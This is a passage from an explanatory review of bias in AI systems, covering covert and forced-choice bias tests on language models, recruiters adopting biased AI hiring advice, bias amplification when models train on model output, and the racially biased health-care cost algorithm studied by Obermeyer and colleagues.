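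Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, which is that bias depends more on whether a model has to choose between groups than on whether the question is direct. They rewrote existing bias tests in two forms, one about a single person (should a school hire Mary as a maths teacher?) and one about a choice between two (should it hire Mary or James?). They then measured the difference between how often a model favoured one side and how often it favoured the other, from 0 for no preference to 1 for a complete one. On most gender tests, the single-person form gave differences of little more than 0.1. When the same models had to choose, they showed larger preferences on every test. On one widely used test of stereotypes, ten models scored between 0.06 and 0.34, where 0.34 means that the model gave the stereotyped answer 67% of the time.

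GPT-4 may therefore have passed the standard tests because it could answer "not enough info", rather than because the questions were direct. Marcuzzi and colleagues criticise Bai and colleagues for dismissing direct tests without trying them as forced choices. They also found that the models' choices were not always biased against the disadvantaged group. The models tended to favour women when they had to give one person an advantage, and overwhelmingly chose men when they had to guess who had written an abusive sentence.

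Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same decisions, in different forms, to copies of one model saved at several points in its alignment training. The questions would vary in whether they are direct or indirect, cover one person or two, and make race obvious or ambiguous. If alignment training does not change the model's associations, bias on the indirect questions should stay the same throughout training. If it makes the model overlook race, bias should rise on the ambiguous prompts and fall where race is obvious. If the forced choice produces the bias, it should appear in both direct and indirect questions. No study reviewed here combines all of these conditions.

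If covert bias persists because a model fails to recognize the speaker's group, telling it which dialect a tweet is in should reduce the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) partly tested this by reusing the 2,019 pairs of tweets and sometimes labeling the dialects. The labels reduced bias in two of the three models when they rated tweets one at a time, but increased it in two models when they were shown both versions of a tweet together. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the earlier study had named African Americans, not the dialect.

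### Compared with people, and with older models

Marin-Llobet and colleagues make three strong claims about this research: that bias in language models is covert, that it exceeds human bias, and that it grows from one generation of models to the next. (They add that people who work with a biased model tend to adopt its preferences.)

The evidence for the first claim is good, at least for models from 2023 to 2025. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, showed no bias when questioned directly. On Bai and colleagues' word test, though, the models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. Models also show some bias openly. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 55% of stereotyped statements about men's and women's occupations.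 In some of those cases it may have been describing who does which job, since the researchers chose occupations that are mostly male or mostly female.

The second claim needs a human baseline, and most of the studies lack a suitable one. Hofmann and colleagues report that the models' stereotypes were more negative than any recorded in experiments with people. But the people in those experiments chose adjectives for a group that the researchers had named, while the models judged the people who wrote tweets, and the study did not have humans judge the same tweets. In an earlier experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, human listeners also judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English.

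Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their word scores with human results, because the model test records choices and the human test records reaction times. They still remark that people link "black" with negativity less uniformly than GPT-4 does. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite Bianchi and colleagues, who compared generated images with the workforce, not with pictures that people would make. Two other sources that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite concern cognitive dissonance and moral decisions, not biases about social groups.

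Better comparisons exist. In Wu and colleagues' hiring game, people and models played by the same rules, and the models divided the invented peoples more sharply between jobs. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) describes a study of trust in which models judged people more rigidly than humans did and could be more consistently biased across demographic traits. Language models may well be more biased than people on some tasks, but the evidence does not yet show that they are more biased in general.

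The claim about generations is often based on comparisons between large and small models. Hofmann and colleagues found more covert prejudice in larger versions of the same models, and Bai and colleagues found stronger word associations in larger models but no relation between size and biased decisions. However, newer models are not always larger. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026), which applied the word test to medicine, found an average bias of 0.45 in ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 in Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model from a newer family.

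Zhao and colleagues ranked their models by how highly users rated them, not by release date, but their results include two pairs of older and newer models from the same company. Averaged over six stereotypes, the scores were:

| Model | Indirect test | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.68 | 0.21 |

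Indirect bias rose in both pairs, which fits the claim, but direct bias rose too, and the claim is that open bias shrinks while covert bias grows. The Llama models also differ greatly in size. The score counts stereotyped answers without subtracting reversed ones, so a model that always chose one name from each group but put them in the blanks at random would score 0.5. Llama 2's average and the race scores of all six models, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.46, are therefore not evidence of a stereotype.

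*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, by Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, offers a clearer comparison between generations. Two of the three people who make the claim worked on it. In the study, models chose which faces looked more competent. GPT-4o made the expected choice 87.8% of the time, and its successor GPT-5 did so 94.3% of the time. Most of the difference came from the least distinct faces, where the figure rose from 70% to 84%, because both models were close to 100% on the others. The bias that increased was about facial features, not social groups.

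Other results suggest the opposite. Many newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used Bai and colleagues' word test on models from four companies, with and without this reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study.

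| Models | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI result compares two different models, while the Claude result compares a single model with reasoning on and off. Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which is neutral but tends to appear near words for bad things, like damage and illness. Reasoning did not weaken those associations, so its effect seems specific to social stereotypes, perhaps because it gives the model a chance to recognise them. That would fit Sun and colleagues' account.

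Marcuzzi and colleagues instead found that step-by-step reasoning increased bias when a model had to choose between two options, and made its choices more consistent across different wordings. They tested mostly different models, and their task also differed in a way that may matter. A model that recognises a stereotype in a list of 16 words can spread its answers evenly, but it can't do that when it has to choose between Mary and James.

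### Whether associations predict decisions

A word test matters to an employer or a court only if it predicts what a model will do. Bai and colleagues found that it did for GPT-4, with the odds of a discriminatory decision about 2.7 times as high for a fully stereotyped word score as for a balanced one. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so it had already paired Julia with weddings when it assigned the workshops. Some of the link may come from the model staying consistent with its earlier answer. The decisions also used the same content as the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, which makes a match more likely than in ordinary use.

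*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested the two tasks separately and found almost no link between them. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest a wealthy family, and eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In one task, each model divided 100 points between possible schools or universities for a person with a given surname. Seven of the eight gave significantly more points to prestigious institutions when the surname was elite than when it was common. The difference ranged from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

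The models also scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The study changed the applicants' names but kept their qualifications the same. In five models, including Gemini, any effect of an elite surname was below a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit set in advance for an effect too small to matter. The results for the other three were too imprecise or too close to the limit to support the same conclusion, but none showed a consistent advantage for elite names. With only eight models, the correlation of 0.20 between association and decision is indistinguishable from zero.

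The surname study is the strongest recent evidence that a model can hold a stereotype without acting on it. But it concerns class, and bias about dialect or race may work differently. The models also had clear evidence about each applicant and did not have to choose between two people. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that forced choices no longer increased bias once the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer. Repeating the surname study with pairs of applicants and little evidence about them would show whether models still avoid acting on the stereotype.

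Small changes to a prompt's wording can affect a model unpredictably, as Hofmann and colleagues note, which complicates all of these results. They averaged over several versions, as did Bai and colleagues. This makes the overall figure more reliable, but a company that screens applicants may use only one version, and its results could be better or worse than the average. Tan and colleagues found with résumés in Singapore that even the group that fares worst can change depending on whether the model scores résumés separately or compares them directly.

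Kondapally and colleagues tested how far the original dialect findings hold up on later models by having Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. Given one tweet at a time, all three models rated the standard English versions more favourably, but the differences were mostly small to moderate. The difference for articulateness was one of the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, and the difference for determination was the smallest, at under 0.2. When DeepSeek-V3 was given both versions together, its differences grew by about half on average. The models were rating the tweets and not their authors, and calling a sentence inarticulate is a milder judgement than calling a person lazy.

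Kondapally and colleagues also trained the Llama model to give both versions the same scores. This training reduced the score difference for about half of the traits and increased it for others. The improvements were less reliable when the model was given the versions side by side.

Models also differ in how they continue a text in the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models a passage in African American English and two possible continuations, one in the same dialect and one in standard English. Most models chose the standard continuation more often, including Microsoft's Phi-4, which chose it 59.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 chose the two about equally often, and Google's Gemma 3 chose the African American English continuation 63.4% of the time.

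## Biased advice to recruiters and models trained on model output

A model's bias can spread and grow after developers finish building the model. People who work with the model may pick up its biases, and its output may become training data for later models.

### Recruiters who follow the model

Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They tested whether reviewers correct a biased system.

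The study recruited 575 people online in the United States, 528 of whom gave usable data, to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half high-paid and half low-paid. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. An earlier group of people had rated the work histories of all four about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, so the researchers counted how often white candidates were in the majority.

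Participants first chose without advice. In three more rounds they saw recommendations that the researchers had scripted to look like an AI system's. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderate bias copied the rates at which three real language models had ranked white candidates' résumés near the top, or reversed those rates. The severe bias recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

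| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderate bias almost exactly, and severe bias about nine times in ten. Results for low-paid jobs were similar but less consistent.

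The design made it easy to accept the AI's advice, because the qualified candidates were about equally good and participants lost nothing by following it. A recruiter who saw the AI pass over a much better applicant might object. The participants were not professional recruiters, although those with some hiring experience did not choose detectably differently from the rest.

Participants who considered the advice unimportant moved only 4 percentage points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. They may have recognised the familiar stereotype and discounted it. Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on biased advice once they noticed the bias. This would not help with a bias that nobody expects.

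Taking an Implicit Association Test before screening may also have helped. For well-paid jobs, it was associated with a rise of about 13 points in the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the figures combine rounds with and without advice, so they do not show that the test helped anyone resist a biased system.

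### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of equally good applicants, one from group A and one from group B, and recommends the applicant from group A in 75 of them. Recruiters with no preference between the groups would agree with the model about half the time if they decided alone, but nearly every time if they saw its recommendation first and followed it. The employer's records would then show experienced staff approving almost all of the model's recommendations, which a manager could easily mistake for proof that the model is good.

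The same records may later become training data. They will show recruiters preferring As by three to one, although the recruiters had no such preference before they started using the model. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written by the researchers who ran the résumé experiment and published by the US think tank Brookings, argues that rules requiring a "human in the loop" are not enough, for a similar reason.

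Having recruiters decide before they see the recommendation prevents copying, but people can absorb a model's bias even when they answer first, as Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Researchers showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers then answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups. Inconsistency in the human answers seems to explain the increase. A network trained on correct labels with a 3-percentage-point bias towards "more sad" had the same bias, while one trained on random labels with that bias answered "more sad" every time.

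Another 50 people then worked with the network for 300 trials. In each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. When the two disagreed, participants switched about a third of the time. They also began to give "more sad" as their first answer more often, up from 50% of the time before working with the network to 61% by the last of six blocks of trials. People who did the task without the network had tended to lose their bias with practice.

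People who saw answers from other people did not drift this way. The label mattered as well as the content. When the researchers labeled the network's answers as a person's, participants reached only 55%, and they reached about the same level when human answers were labeled as AI.

In another task, participants estimated what share of moving dots went from left to right. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates and a biased one skewed them, by about the same amount relative to where they started. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so asking recruiters whether a model has affected their judgement may not reveal much.

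Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement. They used pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%.

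Nobody knows how long these effects last. The experiment also left out the last step of the loop, which would be to train a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first. Still, an employer who wants an independent check on a model should include some recruiters who have never used it.

### A model that learns from its own choices

A model can reinforce its own earlier decisions without further training or any human bias to copy. Wu and colleagues found this in the hiring game with four invented peoples, all equally likely to succeed. If the first doctor a model hires is a Tufa and the hire works out, the model has evidence that Tufas make good doctors and no evidence about anyone else, so it chooses another Tufa for the next vacancy. With a 90% success rate, that hire will probably work out too. After ten such hires, the record might contain nine good Tufa doctors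 and nothing about the other three peoples as doctors.

Researchers call this a failure of exploration. A manager has to divide vacancies between options that have worked before and less-tried options that might be just as good or better, and the models chose too few of the less-tried ones. Newer and larger models sorted the peoples more sharply. On the index of sorting, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw firmer conclusions from past results, which hurts them when the results are mostly luck. Newer models usually do better on standard tests that present one question at a time, so those tests would not reveal the problem.

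Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, helped only sometimes. Making their answers more random had little effect. The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety, on top of the one point for each successful hire:

bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in that class of job)

The first Tufa hired into a class of jobs earns one extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, almost all the models spread the jobs more evenly than random assignment would, though Gemini remained biased. Outside the game, rewarding variety can reduce the number of successful hires if groups really differ in their success rates, perhaps because they have had different schooling.

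Giving the models better information about the candidates also reduced sorting. In a version where models placed refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. Real applications contain much more than a group label, so they would probably produce less sorting than the basic game. However, Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.6 in some versions with more information.

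### How repeated training moves a model

Machine-written text is now common on the web, so developers who collect web text train new models partly on the output of old ones. Suppose a model learns from 100 human-written biographies of engineers, 70 of them about men, and then writes 100 biographies for its successor to learn from.

Two errors can enter here, and one is chance. Even if the model has learned the 70% share perfectly, it might produce 66 men or 74, and the successor will start from that number. Chance errors go in both directions, but over many rounds they tend to eliminate whatever is rare, because once rare examples disappear, later models cannot learn from them. This contributes to model collapse, the gradual loss of variety and coherence in models that learn from model output.

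The other error always goes in the same direction. If each model writes about men 3 percentage points more often than its training data did, the share of biographies about men rises from 70% to 73%, then 76%, and reaches 85% after five rounds, though no single step looks alarming. Writing more biographies in each round would shrink the chance errors but not this one.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tried to separate the two. They studied political slant rather than social bias in the sense of unequal treatment of groups, but the method applies to both. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 US news articles divided equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a new version of every article, and they trained the next model on those versions, repeating the process for ten rounds. One automated classifier labelled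 each article's slant, and another scored its coherence.

After training on the balanced human articles, the model already wrote 54% of its articles with a right-leaning slant. The share peaked at 68% in the sixth round and then levelled off. The text became steadily less coherent and was mostly nonsense by the tenth round. The slant figures for the later rounds are therefore weaker evidence, because a classifier trained on real news may not label nonsense reliably. The researchers also had the model always write the most likely next words, which may have exaggerated whatever slant was already common.

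Their better evidence comes from a second version, in which all the original articles were centrist and they mixed some of these human articles back in at every round. Text quality held up, but the share of the model's articles that were centrist still rose from 73% to 88%. A model can therefore become more slanted while its writing stays coherent.

Wang and colleagues also looked for separate causes inside the model. Among 9,216 neurons, changes in 3,243 tracked slant and changes in 1,033 tracked quality, with only 389 neurons in both sets. They conclude that different neurons drive the two problems. But if the two sets were unrelated, they would overlap by about 363 neurons by chance, and several hundred neurons would pass either test by chance. The counts are compatible with separate causes but are only weak evidence for them.

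### Gender bias over five rounds

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a similar experiment on gender and occupation. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then for five rounds on biographies it had generated. In one version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies. In the other, it wrote new biographies after seeing three real examples.

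After each round, the model was given human-written biographies not used in its training and chose each person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician. The gap score below summarises how differently it recognised the professions of men and women, with zero meaning no difference. The knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%.

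| Round | Gap, continued biographies | Knowledge | Gap, new biographies | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

With continued biographies, the gap widened in the first round while the model's knowledge barely changed. This supports the paper's main claim that bias rises before quality clearly falls. With new biographies, the gap widened for two rounds, then shrank almost to its original size as the model's knowledge fell to the level of guessing. Another bias measure stayed above its starting level in both versions. Proskurina and colleagues write that fairness worsened in every setting, which oversimplifies the gap scores.

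A developer who relied on perplexity, the usual measure of progress, could miss all of this. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is normally better. It fell throughout both experiments, even as the articles in Wang and colleagues' experiment turned into nonsense. Repetitive text is easy to predict, and Proskurina and colleagues measured perplexity on each round's training data, which after the start was the model's own output.

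### Mixing in human data and filtering

Wang and colleagues' first version used balanced human articles. Keeping 10% of them in every round prevented collapse and held the right-leaning share to 42% in the tenth round. Keeping all the earlier data, human and synthetic, gave a share of 43%. Keeping 10% did not stop the drift when the human articles were all centrist. Human data move a model back towards whatever those data contain, so they work poorly as a remedy if they are skewed.

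Filtering for quality has a similar weakness, because a well-written biography can still be stereotyped. Wang and colleagues cite work on image generators by Alemohammad and colleagues, in which keeping only the better pictures helped maintain quality over repeated training. A developer who also wants to limit bias has to check who appears in the data as well as how good the examples are. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the retained articles by slant to restore the balance, but warn that this could increase chance errors and bring collapse back.

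Both experiments used very small models and trained them mainly on their own output. A commercial developer mixes data from many sources and can discard a bad model before release, so the speed of drift in these experiments is a poor guide to its speed in a commercial system.

### Evidence from working recruiters

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that the human and data loops connect, with biased output shaping people's decisions, those decisions entering the next model's training data, and bias compounding with each generation. Each link has some experimental support, but Marin-Llobet and colleagues do not measure the whole chain in real use. To do that, researchers would need an employer's AI recommendations, the recruiters' decisions and several successive versions of the model. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the résumé experiment, calls access to real hiring data "almost impossible" in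 the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

One large study did have such access for part of the chain, and its results are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between 2023 and 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, the software recommends a list of candidates. Recruiters can look through the list before searching the database themselves, or skip it. They do not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

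The study compared selection rates for men and women among qualified candidates. The software's lists were less fair than those of recruiters who worked without it, but recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then did their own search produced the fairest lists. Recruiters who deliberated more also got fairer results.

Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy looked to fill, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed from the start. Kaya works for Jobindex. The study covers only gender, and Jobindex does not know who was hired.

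The Danish recruiters had more freedom than the participants in the American experiment. They contacted about 23 candidates per vacancy and could add people the software had missed, whereas the participants had to pick three people from five in four minutes. Reviewers who can look beyond the model's list can correct it, but they may not keep doing so as the software improves. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua that found signs of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when given a higher-quality AI.

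## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A model can predict its target accurately for every group and still be biased if the target is a poor measure of what matters. The standard example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

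The algorithm helped select patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the people who will benefit most. Since nobody can observe this in advance, they assume it will be the patients with the greatest needs, and buy software to predict who those patients are. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

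The paper does not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the seller as Optum, part of the insurance company UnitedHealth Group. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the total cost of their care the next year. It did not use race. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost were automatically considered for enrollment. Doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

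Predicting cost was reasonable because insurers record it for everybody, sick people generally cost more to treat, and the programs were partly meant to save money. Other developers made the same choice, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

### From unequal access to unequal scores

Spending depends on how much care patients get as well as how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. All of them had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. They cite an experiment in which Black patients, randomly assigned to Black or white doctors, accepted more preventive care from Black doctors.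 Black patients also received a different mix of care, with lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Suppose a Black patient and a white patient each have four chronic conditions, and next year's care will cost $10,200 for the Black patient and $12,000 for the white patient. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the white patient higher. If the program admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, the Black patient would have to be sicker to qualify.

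In the hospital's records, Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. These counts may understate the difference, because people who rarely see a doctor can have unrecorded illnesses. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with equal scores.

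### Why ordinary checks would have passed it

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

average outcome of white patients with score r = average outcome of Black patients with score r, for every r

Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm therefore did little or nothing to amplify the spending gap in its data. But Black and white patients with similar scores differed in how ill they were, which the algorithm had never been trained to predict.

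Comparing selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, because they were sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. Based on these shares, the impact ratio for white patients (their selection rate divided by that of Black patients) is about 0.63. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule from employment law, which flags ratios below 0.8, would have concluded that the algorithm was unfair to white patients.

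To find the bias, the researchers needed to know what the algorithm predicted and have a separate measure of health to compare with its scores. They got both by working with a large academic hospital that used the algorithm, rather than with the manufacturer. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers could link each patient's risk score to insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. Claims alone would have included costs but not the test results that confirmed how ill patients were. Privacy rules kept the researchers from publishing the patient records, so they released their code with an artificial dataset that imitates those records.

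### What the 46.5% figure assumes

The paper's best-known result comes from a simulation in which removing the disparity raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation compared white patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it. It swapped the two when the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and continued until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill.

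The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have that year, which could not have been known when the algorithm assigned the scores. It measured need by the number of conditions, so an underactive thyroid counted as much as heart failure. And every swap replaced a white patient with a Black one, although some white patients below the threshold were presumably sicker than some of those above it. The 46.5% is therefore best read as a measure of how large the disparity was, since a better algorithm would probably not reach that figure.

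To see how the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They used two thirds of the patients for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
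|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though only to 26.7%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that a target closer to need would have raised it to 46.5%, but that figure comes from the simulation, not this experiment. Their main argument does not depend on the number. They warn that an audit may approve a system with the wrong goal if it begins after an institution has chosen what to predict, and they want auditors to ask who chose the target and what the alternatives were.

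The table also shows that the model that found the most illness captured the least cost, so an insurer that mainly wants to save money might still prefer the original target. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that these programs do not reduce costs overall. The programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, which is an argument for predicting either illness or avoidable cost.

### Doctors and the manufacturer

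Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a 2019 press report archived in the AI Incident Database. The company said its cost model was one of many things meant to guide selection, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

The hospital's enrollment records offer a test of that defence. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen patients at random within each level of risk score, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, if any, much like the participants in the résumé experiment who followed a biased recommendation. Enrollment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, so doctors may not have had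 a free choice.

The company was more cooperative in private. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted it after finishing their analysis, and it repeated the work on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equivalent scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers kept working with the company, unpaid, and hoped the change would reach a later version.

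It is unclear whether it ever did. In a letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, New York regulators had told UnitedHealth to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. There is also little evidence about the rest of the industry. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes choosing patients by predicted expenses as "a common strategy", but it cites the 2019 study itself for this.

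### The same mistake with other targets

Researchers call this problem label bias, because the fault lies in the labels, the recorded outcomes a model learns from. Coots and colleagues give the example of a diabetes model trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the disease. Such a model would underestimate the risk for people with little access to doctors, while one trained on blood tests would avoid this error. An older heart model, the Framingham Risk Score, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. Outside medicine, policing models learn from recorded crime, and Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from past investigations.

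Coots and colleagues are generally sceptical of trying to make algorithms fair by equalizing results. For example, lung cancer screening guidance recommends a scan when a person's risk exceeds 2%. Screening every group at the same rate as white people would raise the threshold for Black people to about 2.6%, and many who would benefit from a scan would not get one. This objection does not apply to replacing a bad prediction target. A model that predicts illness better directs care to sicker people, which raises the share of that care going to Black patients.

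A hospital may be able to test its algorithm's prediction target for bias with a small sample of patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisited the choice among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. Its method, AEquity, identified the least biased of the three from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. Someone still has to propose a better target and collect the data for it.

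Language models are harder to correct in this way because their answers don't come from predicting a single medical target. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models on four tasks: writing cases for medical students, diagnosis, treatment decisions and assessing patients' needs. It found frequent bias by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, and less by education. Alibaba's Qwen suggested less pain medication for women and more transfers for uninsured patients. Baichuan left ethnic minorities out of its teaching cases more often than the other two. The bias varied by model and task, so a hospital would have to test the combination it planned to use.

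### Whether hospitals check

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report checking at least some of it for bias. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief from the federal health technology office ASTP, give these figures:

| Hospitals that checked for bias | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least some of their models | 73% | 74% |
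| All or most of their models | 44% | 57% |

The University of Minnesota School of Public Health said that less than half of hospitals in the 2023 survey evaluated their models for bias. That figure seems to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. Checking that many became more common in 2024, but 21% of hospitals that year said they did not know whether they checked for bias. Only about half of the invited hospitals responded, and nobody verified their answers.

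*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) explains that the survey asked whether hospitals had evaluated their models on their own patients' data. The survey did not establish what the hospitals compared. A hospital that compared predicted with actual costs by race could truthfully report that it had checked for bias, but that check would have found almost nothing wrong with Optum's algorithm.

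Hospitals still commonly use AI for this task. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 59% of hospitals used AI in 2025 to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care. The paper gives no newer figures on bias checks.

Local checks also matter for accuracy. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites a model from the medical records company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In outside tests, the model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, far below its advertised performance. Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas evaluate their models less often than wealthier hospitals do. Paige Nong, who led the analysis of the 2023 survey, told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit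 their patients.

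## A hiring vendor whose overall figures hid bias in single jobs

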